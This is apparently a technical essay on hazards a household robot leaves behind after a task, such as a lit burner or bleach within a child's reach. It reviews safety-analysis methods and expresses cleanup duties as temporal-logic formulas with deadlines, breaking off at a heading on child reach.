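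Such limits are a legitimate way to reduce risk if something enforces them. The gripper in the example can lift 2 kg, which is enough for a bottle of bleach or a small pan of soup. The hardware would therefore not prevent the robot from carrying either, so the limit depends on the robot's software or the owner's restraint. For a humanoid sold for general housework, a rule against handling hot or dangerous objects would exclude much of the work.

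Dogramadzi and colleagues did record deferred hazards when they analysed a design for a robot waiter in six sessions in 2011. They applied guide words, prompts such as "omission", "early" and "late", to each step of fetching a drink. In one entry, the robot's storage door fails to open and the arm smashes into it, spilling the drink on the floor and possibly leaving sharp pieces there. The team added a requirement that if the robot drops a cup or knocks one over while away from the bar, it should stop and indicate the spillage.

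In the sample rows the team published, every spill on the floor begins with something going wrong, such as a door that stays shut or a gripper that is too weak, rather than with a robot that does its job properly and leaves a mess. The team also ruled out some spills by assuming that the bar table had its own drainage or that bar staff would promptly clean up.

The same paper describes a 2012 student project that listed what a guide robot might meet in a care home. The student brainstormed the list without visiting one. The list includes cookers, appliance cables, spilt water, detergent on the floor and clutter, which is nearly everything needed for the hazards in the previous section. But it includes the cooker as a source of chemicals or smells, and the vacuum cleaner as a source of noise. The published worksheet on staircases covers the robot failing to notice the stairs and falling down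 them, possibly onto someone.

Other care-robot studies were narrower. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) uses the example of MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed an earlier analysis of MIRAS, an analysis of a therapeutic robot for disabled children, and an analysis of a mobile arm that picked up and moved objects. They found that the first two left out hazards unrelated to the robot's task. The third, the largest they knew of, dealt with failing components, human users and collisions.

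"Rarely" is therefore fair for these studies, but there are only a handful, and most describe research designs from before household robots could cook. A manufacturer's private assessment of a 2026 humanoid could cover these hazards much better.

### Five possible explanations

#### The rows are about robot parts

A stove is not part of the robot, so an FMEA of the robot's components has no row for it. That is much of the reason FMEA misses these hazards, but the robot-waiter study suggests it is not the only one. The team wrote rows for the robot's tasks instead of its components, and recorded an arm that fails to move while picking up a drink as a loss of service with no safety effect. That was correct at a bar, but the safety effect is serious if the arm fails to move towards a lit burner.

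Dogramadzi and colleagues noticed during their sessions that the guide words worked well for finding errors inside the robot but didn't help them identify things around it, apart from those already in its task. Analysing tasks instead of parts therefore helps only if someone has listed the clean-up as a task.

#### Nothing has failed

This explanation is almost sufficient for FMEA, because every component works on the soup evening and there is no failure from which to start a row. Guide words have a related weakness. The guide words the robot-waiter team used define "omission" as the robot not providing a service that somebody intended it to provide. Nobody told the soup robot to turn off the burner, so leaving it on does not count as an omission.

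The explanation works less well for ISO 12100, which also covers machines that are working as intended. A circular saw can cut off a finger without malfunctioning, and any competent assessment of a saw will include that hazard.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explicitly covers hazards that come from "insufficiencies of specification" as well as those that come from failures. The goal "soup on the table" is a household example of such an insufficiency, because it leaves out the state of the burner.

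#### The clock stops when the robot does

This explanation is wrong in its simplest form, because analysts do consider the hours after a task. ISO 13482 has headings for battery charging and for durability, so an analyst who follows it will consider a robot that has been sitting in its dock for hours, or one that is ten years old, and would list an overnight battery fire as a hazard. But analysts focus mainly on energy stored in the robot. They give much less attention to energy the robot has released elsewhere in the house, such as the heat of a burner.

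According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, aircraft engineers judge the consequences of each failure separately for take-off, cruise, landing and other phases of flight, because the same fault can be trivial in one phase and deadly in another. In the published sample from the robot waiter analysis, every row has the same phase, "at bar". A household analyst could add a phase called "robot docked, resident asleep".

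#### Somebody else completes the harm

The soup analysis omits the burner, even though a burner left on can start a fire without anyone doing anything more. The need for a later act therefore cannot explain that omission. It also poorly explains why the bottle and the cord are missing, since machine safety routinely deals with harm that depends on someone's later act, such as a worker reaching past a guard.

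Responsibility may still influence what these analyses record. Dogramadzi and colleagues note that, in the UK at least, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a harm was outside the scope of the undertaking. A robot maker could argue that keeping bleach away from toddlers is a parent's job. That argument is weak if the robot took the bleach out of the cupboard, and weaker still given the guidance that the maker is responsible for the robot's autonomous actions.

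Later actions had a clearer and opposite effect in the robot-waiter study. The team did not record some spills as hazards because it assumed that bar staff would clean them up. The equivalent assumption at home is that the resident will notice the burner.

#### "Stopped" counts as safe

This explanation has more support than the last two. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 defines a protective stop as an interruption that allows "an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes", and a safe state as a condition of the robot. An analyst who has shown that the robot can always stop in time has therefore dealt with many of its hazards, and may reasonably think the analysis is complete.

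Suppose the resident walks up to the stove at 18:05 and comes too close to the robot's arm, triggering a protective stop. Nobody gets hit, so the stop has served its purpose. But the burner is lit, the pan is full, and the robot is standing in front of the stove with an arm it can't use. The 2024 draft also includes a heading for a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped machine from starting again by itself. With one, the robot could stay there until someone resets it. If the resident assumes the robot is only pausing and goes to lie down, the stop will have contributed to any fire that follows.

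According to the 2019 guide, a robot can reach a safe state by slowing down as people approach or steering round them, as well as by making a protective stop. This helps with the burner, though not by design, because a robot that slows down can still reach the knob.

The robot should keep its stop, because an arm that is pinning someone against the counter has to stop at once, whatever is on the stove. The safety of the kitchen should be treated as a separate question. For every kind of stop, the designer has to specify who or what will deal with the burner afterwards. It could be the resident, after a loud and specific warning, or a timer on the stove that works without the robot. Resuming an interrupted duty while the robot is running is a problem for its control software.

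Robot designers already accept that stopping can be dangerous when a person is leaning on the machine. The 2024 draft has a heading for power failure or shutdown in robots generally, and another for loss of power in wearable robots. The MIRAS walking frame is an even better precedent. In Guiochet's description, the robot may start helping a patient to stand only if its battery has enough charge to also help the patient sit down again. The same rule would work for a stove if the robot lit the burner only when it had enough charge left to come back and turn it off. The MIRAS designers had a patient's weight on the handles to remind them of the second half of the job, but designers of a robot that lights a burner have no such reminder.

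The absence of a failure best explains why FMEA misses the burner. Assessments under ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 seem to miss it mainly because analysts consider household objects chiefly when the robot might come into contact with them, and treat the hazard as over once the robot stops. Analysts could change both habits without breaking any rule in either standard.

### Methods that could catch the burner

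Several existing methods would give the analyst a reason to write the missing row.

#### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

ISO 12100 requires designers to consider unintended uses of a machine that people will predictably try. This would bring the stove back into the guide's servant-robot example. Even if the manual limits the robot to harmless objects, some owner will ask it to heat soup, and the assessment has to allow for that.

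According to the guide, a maker who can't eliminate a misuse takes it into account when setting the robot's intended uses and limits, which could mean only one more warning in the manual. And if the maker advertises the robot as a cook, asking it for soup is not misuse. The misuse category would then not cover the hazard from the burner, although it might still cover a resident who cancels the request at 18:05 and walks away.

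#### Systems-theoretic process analysis

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts diagram who or what controls each process, then consider how each control action could be unsafe. An action may be missing, present when it shouldn't be, at the wrong time or in the wrong order. A continuous action may also stop too soon or go on too long. Guidance from the University of York recommends STPA for automated driving, partly because it deals with hazards that arise without any failure.

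In the soup task, heating continues too long after 18:08, when the pan is no longer needed. An analyst could identify the same hazard from the missing action "turn the burner off". The prompts also cover the wet floor, because the robot stopped wiping before the floor was dry. But if the diagram shows the robot controlling only an arm and wheels, with no stove or floor, the prompts can't be applied to anything in the kitchen.

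Other guidance from the University of York, for autonomous systems in general, has one step for the system's interactions with its environment and another for its decisions. For the soup robot, the stove would come up in the first step and the choice to leave it lit in the second.

#### Guide words for the end of a task

Guiochet describes each task by what must be true before, during and after it, and applies six guide words to every condition. The MIRAS standing-up task has nine conditions, which gives 54 combinations to consider.

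A postcondition is a condition that must hold at the end of a task. For the soup task, the obvious one is "the soup is on the table". The guide word "as well as" means that this condition is true but other, unexpected conditions are true too. The analyst then has to consider what else might be true, such as that a burner is lit or the floor is wet. "Part of" covers missing conditions, which could lead the analyst to add "the burner is off" to the list.

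This fix probably takes the least work, since it adds only one question about a list that many software teams already write. But Guiochet accepts that the method won't find every hazard and that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently. A postcondition also applies only when the task ends, so like any final check it would miss a simmering pot that the resident later leaves unattended.

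#### The environmental survey

After the robot-waiter sessions, Dogramadzi and colleagues devised Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which starts with the robot's surroundings. The analyst lists everything in the environment under three broad groups: fixed or background features such as floors and lighting, simple objects and obstacles, and agents such as people, pets and other robots. The method further divides objects by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, so that even an unexpected object fits a category. For each item, the analyst considers how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what the consequences would be and how to prevent them.

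The team also separated a robot's mission, such as delivering a drink, from "non-mission tasks", which include anything the robot has to do to prevent hazards along the way. Turning off a burner after making soup would count as one. The team suspected that non-mission tasks might make up most of what an autonomous robot needs to do.

A survey of the soup kitchen would put all the elements of the accident on one sheet before anyone had described the recipe: the stove, the cloth beside it, the wet patch and the sleeping resident. The analyst would still have to connect them, and the published worksheets show how easily that can go wrong. In the waiter survey, a group listed "water, liquid or broken glasses on the floor", then recorded the danger that the robot might slip and fall over. They proposed that the robot travel slowly and detect irregularities in the floor.

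There is also little evidence for the survey. In its first trial with outsiders, four people applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They identified many safety requirements, but they needed help from the method's inventors and ignored one of the columns. Nobody in these trials compared the survey's results with those of another method on the same robot.

#### Looking after the robot in use

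Some hazards may be easier to manage once the robot is in the home. *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots* (Nakabo, 2019) argues that safety depends on how people operate and manage a robot as well as on the machine itself. The Japanese standard JIS Y 1001 therefore sets requirements for managing a robot service. A care home could use such a system to require staff to check the kitchen after every meal the robot cooks. In a private house, the only person available to check may be the resident, who may have fallen asleep after asking for the meal.

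For a private home, then, the maker has to do more of the work in advance. One small change would be to add a column to the environmental survey for the state the robot leaves each object in. The entry for the stove would be "off, or attended", and for the floor, "dry, or people warned".

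## How can the duty to clean up be written in temporal logic?

An entry such as "off, or attended" doesn't specify whether the burner must be off or attended at every moment, when the task ends, or within ten minutes of the robot walking away. Temporal logic is a notation for stating such requirements exactly. Computer scientists first used it to specify programs that run at the same time, and roboticists have since adopted it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that a goal for the final state does not describe every requirement that applies before the robot reaches that state. With deferred hazards, some requirements also continue to apply after the task ends.

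### Traces, predicates and three operators

A predicate is a statement about the home that is true or false at a given moment, such as $\text{on}$ for "the burner is on". Predicates don't have to be about the robot. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) point out in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that "there is a cup on the table" has the same truth value wherever the robot is, but changes if a person takes the cup away. Similarly, $\text{on}$ becomes false if a resident turns off the burner while the robot is in its dock.

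A trace is the sequence of states that the home and the robot pass through. The traces below have one state per minute, numbered from 0. Three operators turn a statement $\varphi$ about one state into a statement about the trace.

| Operator | Holds at minute $i$ if | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at minute $i$ and at every later minute | $\mathbf{G}\,\text{latched}$: the pool gate stays latched |
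| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at minute $i$ or at some later minute | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{dry}$: the floor will be dry at some point |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\varphi$ (within $d$) | $\varphi$ holds at some minute from $i$ to $i+d$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{shut}$: the refrigerator will be shut within ten minutes |

The formulas also use $\neg$ for "not", $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\to$ for "if … then". $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{F}$ belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express the order of states but not how much time passes between them. The operator with a deadline comes from metric temporal logic, which Tumova and colleagues describe as LTL with explicit time intervals.

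Two combinations of these operators matter most here. A response property, $\mathbf{G}(p \to \mathbf{F}\,q)$, requires that whenever $p$ happens, $q$ holds then or later. A bounded response property, $\mathbf{G}(p \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,q)$, adds a deadline $d$. In both, $p$ creates an obligation that $q$ fulfills.

One state per minute is enough for a burner but too few for a bottle, because a child can open it and drink from it between two states. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks 20 states per second for robot arms in simulated kitchens.

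### One burner, four requirements

Suppose a robot warms some milk for a resident who is upstairs. Nobody else is in the kitchen.

| Minute | Event | on | attended | done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the robot lights the burner | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | the robot leaves the kitchen with the milk | yes | no | no |
| 12 | the robot, back in its dock, ends the task | yes | no | yes |
| 30 | a person comes in and turns the burner off | no | yes | no |

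Each row's values hold until the next row, except that $\text{done}$ is true only in the state at task end. The burner is on for 30 minutes and unattended for 26 of them.

The simplest requirement is the invariant $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{on}$, under which the burner is never on. The trace violates it at minute 0, as would any trace in which the robot cooks, but a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a similar problem in software. A rule that two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time is satisfied if neither ever uses it, so the specification must also require that each program gets its turn. A household specification likewise needs $\mathbf{F}\,\text{served}$ alongside its prohibitions.

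A response property allows cooking:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$$

Here $\text{off}$ is short for $\neg\text{on}$. The trace satisfies this formula because the burner goes off at minute 30 and, we assume, stays off. The formula would still hold if the burner had been unattended for 26 hours instead of 26 minutes. It also doesn't matter who turned the burner off or what had happened by then. If a firefighter had turned the knob at 19:20 on the soup evening, the formula would still be satisfied.

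The obvious repair is a deadline, but it matters when the clock starts. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, give a timed rule for an oven, $\mathbf{G}(\text{OvenOn} \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{OvenOff})$, with the deadline in minutes. A robot that obeyed it could not roast a chicken, even if it stood beside the oven the whole time. It is better to start the clock when the burner becomes unattended:

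$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{on} \land \neg\text{attended}) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(\text{off} \lor \text{attended})\big)$$

This obligation begins at minute 4, when the robot leaves the kitchen. By minute 14 the burner has been neither turned off nor attended, so the trace violates the formula at that point, two minutes after the task ended. The ten-minute limit is only an example, since a pan of hot oil may allow much less time and a full pot of stock allows more.

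Every unattended minute is a trigger with its own deadline ten minutes later, so the deadline for minute 5 is minute 15. One forgotten burner therefore produces sixteen missed deadlines, for the triggers from minute 4 to minute 19. Later triggers meet their deadlines because the burner is off by minute 30. A test that counts violations should count a trigger only when it becomes true, as Huang and colleagues do in *SafeManip*.

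The formula also has a loophole. If the robot looked into the kitchen at minute 13 and left again, the burner would be attended for a moment and a new ten-minute period would begin. Checking every nine minutes is reasonable for stock but reckless for oil. One way to close the loophole appears in an example by El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, about an oven that must not overheat. Whenever its temperature $x$ rises above 400 °F, it has to fall below that within one second and stay below for ten:

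$$\mathbf{G}\big(x > 400 \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,1\,\text{s}]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,10\,\text{s}]}(x < 400)\big)$$

The inner $\mathbf{G}$ requires the improvement to last. In the burner formula, replacing $\text{attended}$ after the arrow with $\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,\text{attended}$ would require somebody to stay for five minutes, so a glance would no longer be enough.

The remaining option is a terminal condition, which is a requirement on the state at task end alone:

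$$\mathbf{G}(\text{done} \to \neg\text{on})$$

The trace violates the terminal condition at minute 12, two minutes before it violates the bounded response property. The terminal condition is also the easiest to check, since a tester has to look at only one state. But if a developer moved the end of the task to minute 31, the robot would pass despite leaving the same burner unattended for the same 26 minutes. The condition would also fail a robot that left stock simmering while the resident watched it, although changing $\neg\text{on}$ to $\neg\text{on} \lor \text{attended}$ would fix that.

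### Why the deadline matters so much

In 1977, Leslie Lamport divided requirements on programs into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In this technical sense, "The burner eventually goes off" is a liveness property, even though its purpose is to keep people safe.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Write $\sigma \models P$ if the infinite trace $\sigma$ has property $P$, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

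$$\forall \sigma:\ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over infinite continuations. In words, every trace that breaks $P$ does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing that follows can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P,$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite trace. However badly things have gone so far, some continuation still satisfies $P$. Alpern and Schneider illustrate the idea with Cicero's "While there's life there's hope."

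The formula $\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$ is a liveness property because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Even if the burner has been on for a year, somebody could still turn it off and leave it off from then on. No finite trace can therefore violate an unbounded response property like this one. As *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes, this means that a monitor watching a running system can never establish that a liveness property has failed. It would not report a violation even if the kitchen were full of smoke.

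With the ten-minute deadline, the same construction fails. At minute 14 the period that began at minute 4 is over, and no later event can put an "off" or an "attended" into it. The bounded response property is therefore a safety property. Writing out the operator shows why. If $\mathbf{X}\,q$ means that $q$ holds at the next minute, then

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,q \;=\; q \lor \mathbf{X}\,q \lor \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,q \lor \dots \lor \mathbf{X}^{10} q,$$

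which depends on just eleven states. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains the shift by the "liveliness" of time itself. The robot may do nothing, but the clock keeps moving, so the deadline is sure to arrive.

If the state includes a timer that starts at zero when the burner becomes unattended and resets when the burner is off or attended, the bounded response property becomes the invariant $\mathbf{G}(\text{timer} < 10)$. Whether a requirement is an invariant or an obligation therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

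Deadlines also make it easier to check whether a household's rules contradict one another. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell study a part of metric temporal logic that can express invariants and bounded response. They prove that an algorithm can always determine whether at least one trace satisfies a given formula in this logic. In principle, a designer could combine all of a home's rules into one formula and learn, before the robot arrives, whether it is possible to keep them all.

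#### Another meaning of "obligation"

Manna and Pnueli sort properties by how often something good must happen: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence). Their hierarchy also has an "obligation" class, which *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic* (2020) defines as combinations of safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or".

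Response properties do not generally belong to that class. A household may light a burner every evening, and each lighting creates a new obligation to turn it off. The unbounded burner rule is therefore a recurrence property, because there is no limit on how many times the burner may have to be turned off. In *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, Manna (2009) calls the recurrence class "response" and lists it separately from "obligation".

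With a deadline, the burner rule is a safety property, and it belongs to Manna and Pnueli's obligation class only because every safety property does. Safety properties are also common requirements. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to the temporal logic software library Spot, classifies 55 widely used specification patterns and finds that 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and only two have "obligation" as their most precise class.

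### When the trace stops at task end

The argument about liveness assumes infinite traces, but a simulation has to stop, usually at task end. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines what LTL formulas mean on finite traces. In this version, called LTL$_f$, $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ holds through the last state, and $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ happens no later than the last state. A finite trace can therefore violate a response property by ending before the response occurs.

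But some formulas lose much of their meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("always, eventually $\varphi$") means only that $\varphi$ holds in the last state. This applies directly to the burner. In any state where the burner is off, $\mathbf{F}\,\text{off}$ is already true, so "if on, then eventually off" amounts to "eventually off" in every state. Hence

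$$\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{off}) \;\equiv\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{off} \;\equiv\; \text{the burner is off in the last state}.$$

If the simulation stops when the task ends, the response property becomes a condition on the final state. A tester who writes this rule in temporal logic then learns only what they would learn by looking at the stove when the robot has finished.

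The collapse happens because "on" and "off" are opposites. A rule such as $\mathbf{G}(\text{spill} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{warned})$, which requires that somebody be warned after every spill, does not collapse. The warning can come at any time between the spill and the end of the trace, so $\text{warned}$ need not be true in the last state.

The milk example gives different results depending on where the trace ends.

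| Requirement | The trace continues past minute 30 | The trace stops at minute 12 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{on}$ | breaks at minute 0 | breaks at minute 0 |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$ | holds | fails, because the burner is still on |
| the ten-minute deadline | breaks at minute 14 | undecided, with two minutes left |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{done} \to \neg\text{on})$ | breaks at minute 12 | breaks at minute 12 |

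LTL$_f$ has no deadlines. If a tester added one and the trace ended at minute 12, the accurate verdict would be that the obligation is still open. A tester who kept the rule that every "eventually" must come true before the trace ends would fail the robot, even though it might be on its way back to the kitchen. A more lenient tester would pass the robot and miss the violation at minute 14.

A trace that stops early also leaves out the moment when the resident leaves the simmering pot unattended. It satisfies the deadline formula because it ends while the resident is still at the stove.

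Computer scientists normally extend a finite trace by repeating its last state forever. Alpern and Schneider do this, as do Manna and Pnueli. It makes sense for a program, whose variables don't change after it finishes. It also happens to give the right answer for the milk pan, since the burner stays on and the deadline passes. But it gives the wrong answer for the stock, because in the extended trace the resident stands at the stove forever and the pot never boils dry.

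Huang and colleagues had to adapt the formulas in *SafeManip* to finite recordings of robot arms. An "eventually" without a deadline can fail only in the last frame of a recording, which leaves no time to see whether the robot recovers. So they gave every "eventually" a limit of five seconds, which is long enough for a dropped object to come to rest but far too short to learn what happens to a pan.

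They also changed how "until" works. The ordinary operator, $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$, requires $p$ to hold until $q$ happens, and requires $q$ to happen. A robot still holding a cup when the recording stops would fail the rule "keep a stable grip until release", although it has done nothing wrong. The team therefore used a weak until, which can be written

$$p\,\mathbf{W}\,q \;=\; (p\,\mathbf{U}\,q) \lor \mathbf{G}\,p,$$

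so that $q$ may never happen as long as $p$ continues to hold. This leniency is right for a cup in a gripper. For a burner it would be wrong, because it would excuse a robot whose recording ended with the flame still lit. Testers have to decide for each rule whether an obligation that is open at the end counts against the robot.

A better solution for deadlines is to keep the simulation running after the task ends. If the task ends at minute 12 and the longest deadline is ten minutes, running until minute 22 settles every obligation the robot had opened by the end of the task. This takes little extra compute, but it still misses a resident who leaves the stock at minute 32. No fixed extension can cover every trigger that might come after the task, so obligations have to persist across tasks, as Tsai and colleagues propose.

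### The bottle, the cord and the door

A burner needs a deadline, but simple invariants can handle the other three deferred hazards, at least until something goes wrong.

| Left behind | Requirement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | $\mathbf{G}((\text{on} \land \neg\text{attended}) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(\text{off} \lor \text{attended}))$ | bounded response |
| Cleaning product in reach | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{reach} \land \neg\text{attended})$ | invariant |
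| Cord on the stairs | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{cord}$ | invariant |
| Unlatched door to a pool | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{open} \land \neg\text{attended})$ | invariant |

In the bottle's row, $\text{reach}$ means that a cleaning product is within a young child's reach. While the robot mops with the bottle beside it, the bottle is within reach but attended, so the robot satisfies the rule. If the robot goes to the next room for a bucket and leaves the bottle on the floor, it breaks the rule immediately. To comply, the robot has to put the bottle back in the cabinet before leaving the room, so the invariant needs no trigger or deadline.

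The invariant is in fact the deadline formula with the deadline set to zero. "Within zero minutes" means "now", so

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{reach} \land \neg\text{attended}) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,0]}(\neg\text{reach} \lor \text{attended})\big)$$

simply forbids the bottle from being both within reach and unattended. A designer can thus use one formula for all these hazards and vary the deadline. Zero gives an invariant, a positive number gives a bounded response property, and no deadline at all gives the liveness property that no monitor can catch anyone breaking. For the bottle, zero is the sensible choice because a child who finds it needs only seconds. A designer might well choose zero for a pan of frying oil too.

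The designer needs a copy of the bottle rule for each container, including any bowl into which the robot has poured bleach.

Like the knife on the counter, the bottle is more dangerous in some homes than in others. For a household of two adults, a designer could relax the rule to $\mathbf{G}((\text{child} \land \text{reach}) \to \text{attended})$, where $\text{child}$ means that a young child is present. But a robot that had left the bottle within reach would then break the rule as soon as a visiting grandchild arrived. $\text{child}$ should therefore become true before a child arrives, for example on the morning of any day when the family expects one.

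The cord can have the strictest rule because the robot gives up little by following it. A robot can't cook without lighting a burner, but it can usually vacuum a landing from a socket on the same floor. If it has to vacuum the stairs with a corded machine, the rule can be relaxed to $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{cord} \land \neg\text{attended})$, provided that a robot facing the other way doesn't count as attending the cord.

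What the resident actually wants is for nobody to use the stairs until the cord is gone, which the weak until can express:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{cord} \to (\neg\text{step}\ \mathbf{W}\ \neg\text{cord})\big)$$

Here $\text{step}$ means that someone is on the stairs. The "until" rule is a poor one to give a robot, because the resident decides when to use the stairs and could violate the rule at any time. It is a good rule for judging an evening afterwards, because it distinguishes between the robot picking up the cord before the resident trips on it and picking it up after. The response property $\mathbf{G}(\text{cord} \to \mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{cord})$ is satisfied in both cases.

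For the door, $\text{open}$ must be true whenever a child could get through, including when the robot has propped open a self-latching gate with a chair. A robot carrying towels to the pool may open the gate because it is there to watch the gate, but it must latch the gate before moving on.

Invariants work less well when their truth depends on someone other than the robot. Suppose the robot leaves the bottle with a resident who is cleaning the bathroom, and the resident walks out to answer the phone. The bottle is now within reach and unattended, which breaks the rule even though the robot did nothing and could not have prevented it from another room. If the rule allowed two minutes to respond, the robot could keep it, but the bottle would be unguarded for that time. In a home with a toddler, the rule should probably count a product the robot has taken out as attended only while the robot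 itself is present. The robot then controls everything the invariant depends on, but it has to wait in the bathroom or take the bottle away before the resident has finished with it.

Obligations with a deadline are therefore most useful for conditions that are tolerable for a short time, or that other people can change while the robot is elsewhere. The burner fits both descriptions, because a cook can safely step into the pantry for a minute, and a resident who is minding a pot may wander off.

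### Handing the burner to a person

A robot that can't return to the stove may still be able to get someone else to deal with it. The formula then needs another way to discharge the obligation, and the choice of predicate matters. University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response*, a catalogue entry for this kind of requirement, uses the example of a machine that suspects a malfunction and has to inform its user within 11 time units:

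$$\mathbf{G}(\text{malfunction} \to \mathbf{F}_{\le 11}\,\text{userInformed})$$

Under such a rule, a robot could discharge its obligation by sending a message to the phone of a sleeping resident. For a burner, the robot should need an answer. Let $\text{held}$ be true while a particular person has acknowledged that the burner is on and is able to turn it off. The requirement becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{on} \land \neg\text{attended} \land \neg\text{held}) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(\text{off} \lor \text{attended} \lor \text{held})\big).$$

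Because $\text{held}$ describes a continuing state, the obligation can return to the robot. If a remote operator accepts responsibility for the burner and then disconnects, $\text{held}$ becomes false and the robot has ten minutes to find another solution. If the designer had recorded the handover as a single event that permanently closed the obligation, nobody would have been responsible for the burner after the operator disconnected.

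A robot can't easily tell when $\text{held}$ has stopped being true. A resident may answer "I'll get it" from the sofa and fall asleep. Each acknowledgement could expire after, say, five minutes, so that the robot has to ask again or look at the stove. But if every acknowledgement also restarts the ten-minute clock, and the resident keeps answering and then forgetting, the burner can stay lit all night without the robot breaking the rule. The designer could prevent this with a second, longer deadline that only "off" or "attended" can meet.

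Turning the burner off ends both the danger and the robot's duty, while a handover ends only the duty. If the robot can do either, it should turn the burner off, unless somebody wants it on.

### After a missed deadline

In the milk example, the trace breaks the ten-minute rule at minute 14, and nothing that happens later can change that. A planner judged only by whether it satisfied the rule would then gain nothing by turning the burner off at minute 15, although the danger is still growing. The designer has to specify separately what the robot owes once it has missed the deadline. Let $\text{late}$ mean that the burner has been on for ten minutes with nobody attending it or holding responsibility for it. One possible fallback is

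$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{late} \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(\text{off} \lor \text{held})\big).$$

By minute 16, the robot must have turned the burner off or woken someone who agrees to do it. In *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues pair each of their 20 rules with a recovery formula that defines when a violation is over. The monitor records the violation, waits for the recovery and starts checking again. For the milk pan, it would record one violation lasting from minute 14 to minute 30. Recording the duration lets a tester distinguish a burner turned off a minute late from one left on until morning. But a recovery formula doesn't make the robot act any sooner, so it can't replace a fallback.

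The fallback may call for different actions from the original rule. As a child may already have gone through a pool door left open and unattended, the robot has to find out where the child is before latching it:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \land \neg\text{attended}) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(\text{indoors} \land \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{latched})\big)$$

Here $\text{indoors}$ means the robot or an adult has confirmed that the child is inside. Nesting one $\mathbf{F}$ in another puts the two steps in order. Two minutes is a long time if a child is in the water, so the robot should also alert an adult as soon as it finds the door open.

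A robot can also miss its fallback, for example if its battery runs out, and adding a third or fourth formula won't help a robot that can't move. But the predicates in the burner rules describe the state of the kitchen, regardless of what caused it. A stove timer that cuts the power at minute 14 also makes $\text{off}$ true, so it can serve as the last fallback.

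## How can a robot tell that it has left something dangerous?

A safety rule about a burner works only if the robot is right about whether the burner is on. The formulas don't specify how to detect predicates such as $\text{on}$, $\text{open}$ and $\text{reach}$, so a designer has to connect each one to a measurement. Simulators make this easy. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that control robots in simulated household scenes. They read the state of stoves and doors directly from the simulated joints, but some predicates still needed fixing. The simulator's standard test for whether one object was on another required the object's reference point to be within 10 cm of the surface below, so a tall wine bottle never counted as standing on anything.

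### Sensors, sight and household facts

A sensor can detect that a burner is on or a door is latched, provided it measures the right thing. A contact switch on a pool gate shows that the gate is closed but not that it is latched, and CPSC warns that a gate that fails to close and latch completely is the weak point in even the strongest fence. A robot without a latch sensor can push the gate to see whether it moves.

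Few homes have a sensor for a cord on the stairs, so the robot has to see the cord and work out where it lies. Mullen, Goyal and colleagues ran into this difficulty with simpler objects in *Don’t forget to put the milk back!*, a project by Amazon and the University of Maryland. Their simulator described a box as in the living room and on the floor, whether it stood against a wall or blocked the doorway, where someone could trip over it.

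A robot that knows exactly where a bottle is still can't tell if it is "within a child's reach". It also needs to know whether any children live in the home or will visit, and how tall they are. Similarly, seeing a person beside the stove isn't enough to tell that the stove is "attended", because that person may be a young child.

### Within a child's reach

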